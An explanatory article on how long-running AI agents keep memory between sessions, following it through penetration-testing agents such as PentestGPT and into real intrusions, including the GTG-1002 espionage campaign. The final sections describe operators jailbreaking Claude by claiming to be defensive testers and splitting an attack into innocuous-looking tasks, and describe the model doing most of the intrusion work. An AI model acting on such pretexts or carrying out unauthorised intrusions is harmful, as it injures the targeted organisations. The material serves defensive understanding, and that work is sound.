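# Persistent action memory in long-running AI agents and its use in cyber operations

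## What an AI agent keeps between sessions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take an action, see the result and choose the next one. Some jobs last far longer than any single run of the model. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of coding agents that work for hours, research assistants that compile a literature review over several sessions and finance assistants that track investments for months. The model itself carries nothing over between runs, so the software around it saves a record of what the agent is working on, how far it has got, which accounts and keys it may use and which orders still apply. The agent reads this record when it starts again.

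"Persistent action memory" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for the saved state that lets an agent resume acting. This state consists of targets or work items, progress, credentials, and standing instructions, which are saved orders that the agent rereads in later sessions and treats as still in force. Researchers and vendors usually write of long-term memory, agent memory or progress logs, but those terms also cover a chatbot's note that its user is vegetarian.

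In computer security, an agent needs the same kind of record whether it repairs a company's servers, tests them for weaknesses with the owner's permission, or breaks into them.

### Why the model starts from nothing

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed in training and don't change in ordinary use. At each step the model takes in text, produces a continuation, and retains nothing. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls a model that turns one input into one output in this way "stateless". The model appears to remember earlier parts of a conversation because the harness, the software around it that runs its tools, builds its input and saves state, sends the earlier text in again at every step.

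The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, the contents of the window are lost unless the harness has saved them elsewhere. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that each new session begins "with no memory of what came before".

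Anthropic now lists a context window of 1 million tokens for its recent models, whereas 200,000 used to be a usual size. But a larger window only postpones the problem. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that more room improves recall within a session but doesn't carry the contents into the next one. Anthropic's engineers also describe "context rot", in which a model retrieves information from its window less accurately as the number of tokens rises. This happens in all models, though the decline is gentler in some.

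Suppose a company asks an agent to install a security update on 400 servers. The agent reads inventories, runs installers, reads their output and works through the failures, producing 5 million tokens of history. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens, so the job fills 25 windows, with 24 handovers between them. At each handover, the agent passes on a note of 3,000 tokens, or 1.5% of a window. (Counting the space these notes take up would push the job into a 26th window.) By the last handover, the note has to summarize 4.8 million tokens of work, a ratio of 1,600 to 1. Divided equally, it would have 7.5 tokens for each server, which is too few for a name, a status, a date and the evidence. A window of 1 million tokens would cut the number of handovers to four.

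### The memory cycle

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, use, sharing, and deletion or rollback. For a single agent, five operations are easier to follow. The agent writes an entry, the harness stores it, a later session retrieves it, a person or program summarises it, and someone may eventually delete it.

An agent may save something to memory because a user asks it to or because it decides to itself. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the model saves what it expects to be useful in a future conversation and skips whatever it could work out again from the code, though it can misjudge what will be useful. With the file-based system in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model requests a file operation, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. Anthropic's service also adds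 a reminder to the model's input to check its memory before doing anything else, to record progress as it goes and to assume that its context may be reset at any moment. Recording progress along the way protects the patching agent's work. If the agent waited until the end of a window to write its note and the machine crashed at token 190,000, the note would be missing up to 190,000 tokens of work.

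Saving a claim to memory can change it. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The wording in the stored notes was sometimes more confident than the user's. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less, which suggests that their reliance came partly from the wording.

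Where the record is stored determines who can inspect it later. It may be in a folder on one laptop, a company database or a service hosted by the model's provider. A well-designed harness records each entry's provenance, meaning where the entry came from and who or what wrote it. Claude Code adds the time of writing to memory files that have a header, so the user and the model can see how old a fact is. The timestamp alone doesn't show whether the fact came from a tool's output, a user's remark or the agent's guess.

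Retrieval puts stored text back into the model's context window. Gadgil and colleagues distinguish files that the harness loads automatically at the start of every session from files that an automatically loaded file only refers to. Referenced files enter the window only if the agent decides to open them, so an entry in one can sit on disk for months without having any effect. Once an entry is in the window, it is part of the text the model uses to plan and choose tools.

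An agent has to summarise its notes as they grow. At the start of a conversation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's own notes, whichever limit comes first. If the agent writes past the limit, the harness accepts the file but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because anything beyond the limit will be missing at the next load. The agent then merges entries, drops stale ones and moves detail into separate files. Anthropic also describes a process called "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. Merging has side effects that are hard to see from the entries. Lin and colleagues review work by Pan and colleagues in which changing the order in which an agent consolidated its experiences could alter its later behaviour, even though every experience was valid.

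Deletion is the part of the cycle most often left incomplete. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps memory files until the user or the model removes them. A person who doubts a six-month-old note may therefore find that the transcript behind it has been deleted.

Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, observe that vector databases (searchable stores, explained below) use "soft" deletion, which marks an entry as deleted but leaves the data in place until a resource-intensive clean-up. Entries that an agent has derived from other entries are even harder to remove. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Shang and colleagues of agents that turned past work into reusable skills and then built further skills on those. When the researchers removed the harmful original skills, the agents recovered little of the performance they had lost.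 Removing every skill built on them as well recovered more, but not all of it. Expiry dates and forced deletion can act as safeguards, but only if they also remove copies and derived entries.

### What survives a restart

The idea of giving a model a small working memory and a larger external store goes back to MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Gadgil and colleagues, MemGPT borrowed the two-tier memory of an operating system, with a main context and external storage, and let the model call functions to manage both. The products that companies documented in 2025 and 2026 keep this division but differ in what they store externally.

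#### Compaction

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue within the context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the model writing this summary on the provider's server, either when the developer asks for one or when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens. The developer can keep the latest turns word for word, and can replace the default summary instructions if they drop something that a later turn needs. OpenAI's service instead returns an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning, and the company states that the item is not meant for people to read. An auditor therefore could not open the item to learn what an OpenAI-based agent kept from one window to the next.

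A compaction summary is part of the conversation, so it survives a restart only if the harness saves the conversation. Compaction loses the original wording and whatever the summary left out. Claude Code restores some of this after a compaction by rereading the project's main instruction file from disk, along with up to five of the files the agent worked on most recently. If one of those recent files exceeds 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only a reference to its location. An order that the user gave only in conversation is lost if the summary omits it.

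A milder technique related to compaction clears only old tool results. Anthropic recommends it for output that the agent can fetch again, because the record of the call remains. The patching agent could safely clear a server inventory this way, but it might not be able to recover an installer's one-off error message.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that all such methods involve irreversible decisions about what to keep, and that it is difficult to know in advance which tokens a later step will need. Elsewhere, Anthropic's engineers advise combining compaction with files for long-running agents.

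#### Text files loaded at every start

Plain text files are the simplest durable store. Claude Code uses files named CLAUDE.md, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses AGENTS.md. People write most of these files, agents can update them, and the harness loads them into the context window at the start of each session. Claude Code keeps the agent's own notes in a separate folder.

Anything saved to disk survives a restart, a compaction and even a change of model, since any model can read plain text. The agent loses whatever was not written down, along with any lines of its own index past the loading limit. Claude Code's own notes also stay on one machine, so an agent that restarts on another computer begins without them. Despite these limits, the files have a large practical advantage because a person can open, read and correct them.

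#### Searchable databases

When the record grows too large for the harness to load at every start, the harness has to search it. A key-value store returns the entry saved under an exact label. A vector database searches by meaning. A separate model converts each entry into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. The harness converts the agent's question in the same way and returns the entries whose vectors are closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the entry's vector *e*, *q·e* / (|*q*||*e*|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

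All entries survive a restart, but the agent can use only those the search returns. The search ranks entries by similarity, which is a poor guide to whether an entry is true or when it was written. Suppose the store holds "update failed on server 112" from Tuesday and "update succeeded on server 112" from Wednesday. Both are similar to a question about server 112, so unless the harness also sorts by time, the agent may see the older entry first or see only that entry.

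#### Temporal knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as connections between things. Each server, account and software version is a node, and each relation between two of them is an edge: server 112 *runs* version 4.1. A temporal knowledge graph adds the period for which each edge held. One fact then has the form

(server 112, runs, version 4.1, from 3 March, until 9 March)

and the next

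(server 112, runs, version 4.2, from 9 March, until further notice).

To update the graph, a model first extracts candidate facts from new text, such as an installer's report. The software then matches the names to existing nodes, deciding, for example, whether "srv-112" and "server 112" are the same machine. Next, it looks for existing edges that the new fact contradicts. It keeps any such edge but fills in its end date, then adds the new edge. To answer a question about a time *t*, the software returns the edges for which start ≤ *t* < end. Some designs also store the dates when the system recorded each fact and when it withdrew it. These dates make it possible to distinguish what was true on 9 March from what the agent's memory recorded as true on that day, which text notes tend to blur.

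The facts, their connections and their history survive a restart. The graph loses anything that the extraction step did not turn into an edge, which often includes doubt ("it seems to have worked" becomes *runs version 4.2*). A wrong match between names can also make the graph treat two machines as one. Lin and colleagues note, however, that an auditor can inspect a graph edge alongside its sources. They contrast this with MemT-1.0, a design in which each update alters a matrix of numbers, so correcting a single fact requires evidence of which updates produced it.

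#### State held by an orchestrator

In larger systems, an orchestrator, a program or agent that divides a job among other agents and collects their results, can keep the record for all of them. The record lists the tasks, the agent assigned to each and the results so far. According to Wibowo and Polyzos, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, treats memory as a complete graph of the program's execution and saves it at checkpoints, from which a restarted program can continue.

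Anthropic's *Managed Agents* service takes a similar approach with a log. Anthropic first ran the model's harness, working environment and history in one container (an isolated package of software), so when a container failed, the history was lost. It then moved the history to an append-only log outside the container, where the harness can add events but not remove them. (Anthropic calls this log a "session", although it can outlast many runs.) If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The log also limits the damage from compaction, because the harness can reread the original events around a particular moment.

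This is the most complete of the five records, but it still has gaps. A worker's private context is lost unless the worker sent it back. In Claude Code, for instance, a subagent returns a summary to the main agent, but not the large files it read. The record may also lack the outcome of an action that was in progress during a crash. If the agent ordered a restart of server 112 and the harness crashed before recording the result, the next harness has to check the server or risk restarting it twice.

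### Four kinds of content

Knowing the storage type reveals little about the contents, which matter more for security. Part of what an agent stores, its work items and progress, looks harmless. For software projects that span several sessions, Anthropic recommends using the first session only to set up the memory files: a checklist that defines the scope of the job, a log of what the agent has done and what comes next, and a pointer to any start-up script. In each later session, the agent reads the files, works and updates the log before the session ends. In the patching case, the checklist is the list of 400 servers and the log records the status of each.

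Credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) differ from the other content because anyone who copies them can use them. Anthropic states that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information to memory files, and advises developers who need a stronger guarantee to strip such data out before the application saves the file. For many tools, the service described in *Managed Agents* keeps the tokens in a vault. A go-between fetches the right token when the agent calls a tool, so neither the harness nor the environment where the model's code runs ever holds it. OpenAI's compaction keeps the label of an external tool server, but the developer's application has to supply the address and credentials again with the next request. Under arrangements like these, someone who steals an agent's notes can learn what it was doing but doesn't get the credentials needed to continue.

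Progress entries go stale as the work moves on, and passwords stop working when somebody changes them, but a standing instruction such as "Restart servers only at night" applies until a person deletes it, even if the reason for it is gone. According to Anthropic, its instruction files are context rather than enforced configuration, so the model tries to follow them but may choose arbitrarily between two that conflict. A company that must prevent daytime restarts therefore needs a control in the harness that blocks them regardless of what the model decides. An instruction that appears only at the start of a long conversation can also drop out of the context window, a failure that Wibowo and Polyzos describe for safety rules in particular.

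### When the note is wrong

In the example of the 400 servers, the agent installs the update on server 112 during its ninth context window, and the installer reports success. The new version takes effect only after a restart, and the standing instruction delays restarts until night. With the window nearly full, the agent writes "112: patched" when it should write "112: installed, restart pending".

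The tenth session starts with the note but not the installer's output. Nothing in the agent's context window contradicts the entry for server 112, so the agent moves on to the next server. A few handovers later, the note is close to 3,000 tokens, and the agent saves space by merging entries 1 to 230 into one line, "1–230: patched". That line omits server 112's date and individual status, and it is correct for most of the other 229 servers. The final report lists all 400 servers as patched, although server 112 is still running the vulnerable version.

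The opposite mistake would have done almost no harm. If the agent had marked a patched server as unpatched, a later session would have visited it again, found the update in place and corrected the note. But when a server is falsely marked "done", no one checks it again. An attacker who planted the same false entry, a technique known as memory poisoning, would get the same result.

Better storage gives only limited help. An append-only log would still show the installer's message with no restart after it, but someone would have to suspect the entry before they searched the log. A temporal graph could record "installed" and "running" as separate states if its designer had thought of the distinction. The reliable remedy is to query the server for the version it is running, rather than rely on memory. Similarly, Anthropic's guidance for software projects is that an agent should mark a feature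 complete only after an end-to-end check, not when it has written the code. If checking the version took 500 tokens per server, checking all 400 servers would take 200,000 tokens, which is one extra context window, or 4% of the job.

The same four fields could describe maintenance, a security test authorised by the owner, or an intrusion.

| Field | Patching servers | Authorised test | Intrusion |
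|---|---|---|---|
| Work items or targets | Servers that need the update | Systems that the client agreed to include | Systems whose owner agreed to nothing |
| Progress | Installed, restarted, checked, failed | Weaknesses found, confirmed, ruled out | Systems entered, data taken |
| Credentials | A maintenance account | Accounts that the client lent or the tester found | Stolen accounts |
| Standing instructions | Restart only at night | Stay within the agreed scope and dates | Pursue the operator's aim until told to stop |

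The table is easy to read because it includes the facts about consent. A real note may contain only machine names, statuses, a login and an order to continue. Whether the owner agreed depends on a contract or conversation outside the note, and the note may omit or misstate that agreement.

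## Penetration-testing agents that record their own progress

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system with the owner's agreement. The tester looks for weaknesses, exploits them to show that they are real, and explains how to fix them. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability assessment, exploitation and post-exploitation, which includes the report. Testers use the same techniques as intruders, but their work is lawful because they have a written scope, which lists the systems, methods and dates, and permission from someone entitled to give it. They record findings as they work and turn them into a report at the end.

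### Why the scope has to survive

Suppose a hospital group hires a firm to test 60 of its servers over two weeks and excludes the servers that run bedside monitors. Whenever the agent picks a target, it needs to know which servers it may test and which are excluded. It also needs to know when its permission ends, because the same login would be unauthorised a day later. It needs its earlier findings, since a password found on day two may open a database on day nine. For the report, it needs a record of what it did to each server, how the server responded, and which test accounts it created, so that the hospital can delete those accounts.

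If the agent's notes lose the password at a handover between context windows, the agent wastes an afternoon finding it again. Losing the exclusion is more serious, because the agent may then use the password to log in to a server that runs bedside monitors. The agent can rediscover the password on the network, but no scan will reveal the exclusion, which exists only in the contract and in the agent's notes. Claude Code's rule is to save what the agent can't work out again, which here means saving the scope first.

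The scope in an agent's notes may also be false, because intruders can claim to be authorised testers, as the operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign did in 2025.

### The task tree in PentestGPT

PentestGPT began with a study of how ordinary chatbots fail at penetration testing. Deng and colleagues took 13 machines from the training platforms HackTheBox and VulnHub and split the attack on each machine into sub-tasks, 182 in all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard proposed the steps. A human expert carried them out exactly as written, even when they were plainly wrong, and reported the results to the model. GPT-4 did best, solving five machines and completing 95 sub-tasks.

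The models handled single steps well but lost track of the test as a whole. Across 195 trials, the most common cause of failure was lost session context, with 74 cases, compared with 55 for invalid commands. (The listed causes add up to 285, so some trials had more than one.) The models lost track partly because earlier results no longer fitted in the context window. They also favoured whatever had come up last, so they dug into one service and neglected openings they had already found elsewhere.

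Deng and colleagues doubted that simply enlarging the context window would solve the problem, because a single tool can produce thousands of tokens and the largest GPT-4 window then held 32,000. They also considered a vector database, but security test results are so alike that similarity search often mixed them up.

The Pentesting Task Tree is a written outline of the whole test. Formally, it is a pair (*N*, *A*), where *N* is a set of nodes and *A* assigns each node *n* a set of attributes *A*(*n*), each with a name and a value. Every node except the root has exactly one parent. In practice, the model writes the tree as a nested list. For example, "Test the web service" might have the status "in progress", while "look for hidden pages", nested under it, has the status "to do".

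PentestGPT divides the work among three model sessions. One keeps the tree and picks the next task, another turns the task into concrete steps, and a third condenses the tools' output. After each result, the first session updates the tree and then checks that only the leaves, the nodes with nothing below them, have changed. If anything else has changed, the model redoes the update, because a single test result shouldn't change the plan above it. The human operator can also question the model about the tree and correct it.

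The published example of a tree contains tasks, statuses and findings, but no scope. In a sample conversation, the tester answers GPT-4's request for the scope with the address and operating system of one practice machine. That was enough for a laboratory with one target at a time, but it means the benchmark measured how far the system got and could not show whether the system would have stayed within scope.

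PentestGPT with GPT-4 solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium one. PentestGPT also completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. In a further trial on ten machines then active on HackTheBox, it solved five, succeeding in 17 of 50 attempts at a total cost of $131.50.

The comparison with plain GPT-4 rules out a stronger model as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Deng and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Without the session that holds the tree, PentestGPT completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. GPT-4 alone completed about 63% as many (1/1.586), so the reduced system did worse than GPT-4 alone. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the remaining modules cluttering the conversation with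 extra text. The tree and the planning around it clearly helped, but removing the session removed both, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from memory.

*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that human intelligence contributed to PentestGPT's success to an unknown degree, citing a demonstration in which one of the tool's authors carried out some steps independently. In the benchmark, however, testers were told not to contribute their own ideas.

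### Better memory or a better model

Memory has since become a standard part of such systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists it as one of four components that recur across 36 systems, along with planning, tool integration and self-reflection. The survey also finds that PentestGPT's tree has difficulty representing parallel tasks or a return to an earlier point. Agents still need some record of their progress for the same reason as before. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) explains that a test depends on facts found many steps earlier, and that an agent that loses one continues reasoning from a false understanding of the situation.

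Reported gains from newer designs can be very large. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) report that their system succeeded in 84.29% of attempts, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT under matched conditions. But they designed it to reduce invented technical details as well as forgetting, so the gap can't be credited to memory alone.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the PentestGPT group, suggests that the model often matters more than the design around it. The group ran five existing systems with several models. On 104 web security tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the original PentestGPT's score from 27% to 42%, a gain of 15 points. The gap between the best and worst of the five systems was only 12 points with GPT-4o and 9 with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that features such as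 PentestGPT's summaries mostly made up for the small context windows of older models.

In their sample of 200 failed runs, 18% of the failures still came from lost context, typically a credential that the agent found early and no longer had when it needed it. The group's new system, PentestGPT v2, therefore keeps a database of machines, services, credentials, open connections and vulnerabilities outside the conversation. Each entry has a timestamp and a link to the step that produced it. The software gives the model only the entries relevant to the current task. Deng and colleagues had measured a fall in accuracy from 94% to 78% when the context window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

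With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 completed 91% of the web tasks, against 54% for the original on the same model. The design evidently still mattered, but v2 also had better tools and a planner that estimates the difficulty of each route. In the paper's ablations, the tools contributed most on short tasks, while the planner and memory produced the gains on longer ones. Difficulty estimates alone reduced the share of failures due to planning and lost state from 58% to 27%. One of the four signals used for these estimates is how full the context window is, so planning and memory overlap even here.

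*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of memory. The paper compares the old PentestGPT running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, with the current autonomous version running Claude Opus 4.8. The old system always solved the easiest of three practice machines but stalled on the other two, with about half of the sub-tasks done. The new one solved all three every time. The model, harness, autonomy and memory had all changed, so this comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

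Within each version, however, they kept the model fixed and switched an extra memory layer on and off. The layer recorded what the agent had already examined and passed these notes to the planner before it chose the next task. Every run in the table below reached its goal, and the figures are averages.

| Machine and version | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2, new | 3 decisions, $0.82 | 3 decisions, $0.79 |
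| Bob, new | 9.3 decisions, $5.99 | 9.0 decisions, $5.98 |
| Tr0ll, new | 9.0 decisions, $3.60 | 6.3 decisions, $3.04 |
| Metasploitable 2, old | 2.4 cycles, 99 seconds of reasoning in each | 2.4 cycles, 287 seconds of reasoning in each |

The layer seems to have helped only on Tr0ll, and Lovelace and colleagues don't trust that result. They ran each condition three times, and on Bob the cost of identical set-ups ranged from $1.84 to $10.28. More importantly, the new version never repeated a discovery task with the same objective, with or without the layer, so there was no forgetting for the layer to prevent. The tasks on these machines were too short to test whether it could. The machines also have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training.

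The current version already had a good memory of its own. Each model call starts in a fresh session, and a database holds the tasks, attempts and observations. An observation enters the record only if it is an exact extract from real output, so a model's mistaken summary can't become a finding. The planner receives only four recently closed tasks, six recent observations and whatever the current work depends on. Three longer runs hit the provider's usage limits, and the researchers resumed them from the database.

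Those three runs, against a harder machine called Enigma, used Claude Opus 5 without the extra layer, and all failed. The agent kept breaking its questions about the same two services into narrower ones, creating 56 to 59 tasks in each run, and in two of the runs it never attempted an exploit. As before, it repeated no task with the same objective. The old system's three stalls were broadly similar, although in one the agent redid an analysis as if it had never happened. In all three stalls, the transcript contained useful findings that the agent failed to act on. Lovelace and colleagues therefore suspect that planning is the tighter limit, and propose rerunning Enigma with the layer on.

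In the current PentestGPT, the model proposes a task, and ordinary code controls the scope and decides whether the task may run, so the boundary doesn't depend on the planner's memory. These scores don't measure that change, but it may be the more valuable one for authorised work. Such code can still be crude. Lovelace and colleagues had to repair a check that rejected tasks for mentioning a forbidden action, even when the description said the task would *not* perform it.

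### The same tools in intrusions

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a suspected China-linked actor that used two agent-based security tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor paired Hexstrike with Graphiti, a memory system built on a temporal knowledge graph. The graph kept a lasting record of the attack surface (the parts of the targets' systems that an outsider can reach). According to the report, this let the agent choose its next reconnaissance tool by itself. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real.

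An attack surface changes as a company adds and removes servers, so a graph with dates is a suitable way to track it. But Google describes the case in only one paragraph. It does not compare this setup with Hexstrike alone, say how long the agent used the graph, or give an example of a decision that depended on an old entry. It also does not mention saved credentials or standing instructions. The paragraph establishes that the actor used persistent memory for targets and progress, but not whether the memory made the operation more successful.

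In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported that a criminal group was using PentestGPT. The group, UAT-10147, is Chinese-speaking and breaks into web servers to steal data and to manipulate search results for profit. Talos traced a compromised machine to a download server with publicly viewable files, including a list of about 170,000 URLs. The group had split the list into 17 files of about 10,000 URLs each because scanning it all at once was slow. It had installed PentestGPT on its control server and used it to scan web servers and run known exploits. It broke into at least one website this way and collected information about the machine hosting it.

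The 17 files list work items, but Talos's account doesn't show that they served as an agent's memory. Talos describes people dividing up a text file, and doesn't report that PentestGPT tracked its progress through the list. Talos also doesn't name the version of PentestGPT, so it is unclear whether the group had the one with the task tree, where a human runs each step, or the autonomous one with a database.

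Other files are closer to an agent's record. An AI tool had written a findings log of confirmed access to one server. It had also written an attack guide, whose ninth section documented a real intrusion, including the target's details and the secret keys used against it. A later session or a human colleague could have resumed from these notes, but Talos found no evidence showing whether either did. Talos also judged that AI-written guidance and automation help such groups work at scale with less expertise, but that judgement is about the whole toolkit.

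### Whether such tools should be open

Defenders have practical reasons to want these tools to be public. Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity professionals, and automated tests could cover some of the work. Lovelace and colleagues add that a defender can run an open model and harness against a known machine without asking a provider, see within hours where the agent gets stuck, and repeat the exercise with each new model. Anthropic blocked some of their own early runs as high-risk activity until they obtained approval through its verification programme.

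The case for restriction starts from the same ease of access. Nobody checks who downloads PentestGPT or what they use it against. Its creators promoted ethical guidelines and built in monitoring, but anyone who runs the open code on their own server can delete the monitoring. Running on ordinary university hardware, with no provider to refuse a request, Kimi K2.5 completed about half of the sub-tasks on the machines it failed to solve. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which more capable agents improve defence and make attacks more destructive.

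The group UAT-10147 used PentestGPT against a real website. But it also relied heavily on publicly known vulnerabilities and on Metasploit, a long-established attack framework, so it might have managed many of its intrusions without a language model.

PentestGPT has been public since 2023 and nobody can recall the copies, so withdrawing it now would mostly inconvenience people who follow rules. Restricting memory software makes even less sense, because a system like Graphiti can record information about a company's customers as readily as its security weaknesses. It makes more sense to control access to the model, since a provider can refuse unknown users and admit verified testers. How much this achieves depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Lovelace and colleagues can't measure that gap, because they ran Kimi only in the old harness and Claude only in the new one.

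## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for cyber espionage. It named the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for attackers who misuse AI) and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* gives the number as four.

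Anthropic believes the GTG-1002 campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. It ran over several days and many sessions, so the attackers needed a record their agents could use to resume work.

### The division of labour

The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to outside software. After a person entered a target, the framework divided the job among several instances of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, found and tested weaknesses, collected credentials, used them to reach other systems, and sorted the stolen data.

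People decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials on other systems, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. It estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

The report gives timings for two tasks. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore about 1% to 14% in these examples. The higher overall estimate presumably includes other work, such as choosing targets.

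Neither estimate appears to include the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest and most human-intensive part.

### Where the attackers kept their records

Anthropic's report describes the saved state in three ways. In one passage, the framework's orchestration logic maintained the state of the attack, moved the attack from phase to phase and combined results across sessions. In another, Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so the operators didn't have to reconstruct its progress by hand. A third passage describes structured files in Markdown, a plain-text format, that recorded the services found, stolen credentials, extracted data, techniques used and progress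 of the attack.

All of this can be true of one system, because Claude's context could persist only if some program saved material and reloaded it. Anthropic doesn't describe the arrangement in full, but it was most likely as follows.

| Place | Likely contents | After a session ended |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration logic | Each target's phase, open tasks, combined results | Survived if the framework saved it |
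| Claude's context | Material for the task in hand | Lost unless a program saved and reloaded it |
| Text files | Services, credentials, stolen data, techniques, progress | Survived on disk |

Suppose an agent finds a weakness late in the day and needs approval to exploit it. The orchestrator records that the target is waiting for a decision, and the text file holds the evidence. When the operator approves the next morning, the orchestrator starts a new session with the relevant part of the file in its context window. If the orchestrator lost the target's status, a person could work it out from the file, but the status would be of little use without the file. Anthropic supports part of this picture in its shorter post, which says that the files would help the framework plan the next stage, so they were evidently more than reports for people to read.

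Anthropic is less clear about what the orchestrator was. It writes that the framework used Claude "as an orchestration system", but also that orchestration logic managed Claude as one component of a larger system. The orchestrator may have been ordinary code, an instance of Claude, or both. Ordinary code can store a status exactly, whereas an instance of Claude would have had to rely on notes and summaries, with the risks of compaction. Anthropic also doesn't explain which record took precedence if the orchestrator listed a password as valid and the text file listed it as rejected.

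*Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, places the persistent state on dedicated penetration-testing servers that the agents reached through MCP. It places the Markdown files on local systems, where the attackers gathered data before removing it. Anthropic says only that automation frameworks built around MCP servers let the agents maintain state. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model, and it doesn't have to run on a separate machine. Because the entry follows Anthropic's account, it can't independently confirm where the state was.

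The location matters because Anthropic's main remedy was to ban accounts. A ban cuts off access to the model and to anything stored with the provider, but it doesn't delete text files on the attackers' own machines. A person or a different model could read those files and continue the work. Anthropic doesn't report whether the group did this, and it can see only the use of Claude.

State-keeping is also hard to see in a list of attack techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic and designed the score, attribute it to the way the group chained techniques together, for which ATT&CK has no category. In MITRE's entry,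 the persistent state appears only in the description of a technique about servers, and the agents' record-keeping comes under "Generate Content".

### Interruptions, separate targets and new teams

According to Anthropic, the files made it easier to resume a campaign after an interruption. Some interruptions were probably routine. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. On that schedule, the files had to cover gaps of 15 hours between working days and 63 hours over a weekend. An agent could in principle continue overnight, but only until the next decision that needed a person.

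The agents also worked on several targets in parallel, with a separate operational context for each. In some attacks, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints (the addresses at which software accepts requests). If the framework had mixed these records, an agent might have tried one company's password on another company's systems, wasting time and possibly alerting the second company. Separate records also let the framework give an agent only the history it needed, leaving more room in the context window.

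Anthropic also says that the files allowed operators to hand campaigns to one another. Evidence also suggests that, once the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals, the group gave additional teams persistent access, meaning a way back into the victim's systems, such as a hidden account. Anthropic doesn't say whether the new teams received the files too. The files would have been useful because a team that receives a login still needs to know what the login gives access to and what earlier teams have taken.

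The 2025 report mentions targets, progress and credentials, but not saved standing instructions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does describe them, and says that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One of these attackers, GTG-10007, was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly fifty organisations. The group saved all four kinds of content between sessions: target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each operation and standing instructions.

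### Tasks that looked legitimate alone

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators deceived it by claiming to work for legitimate security firms on defensive tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, explains why such tasks attract little suspicion. Security staff scan networks, test logins and summarise results every day, so each request could have come from someone examining their own systems. The purpose became visible only as the requests covered more of a target, confirmed its weaknesses, went deeper into its systems and extracted more data.

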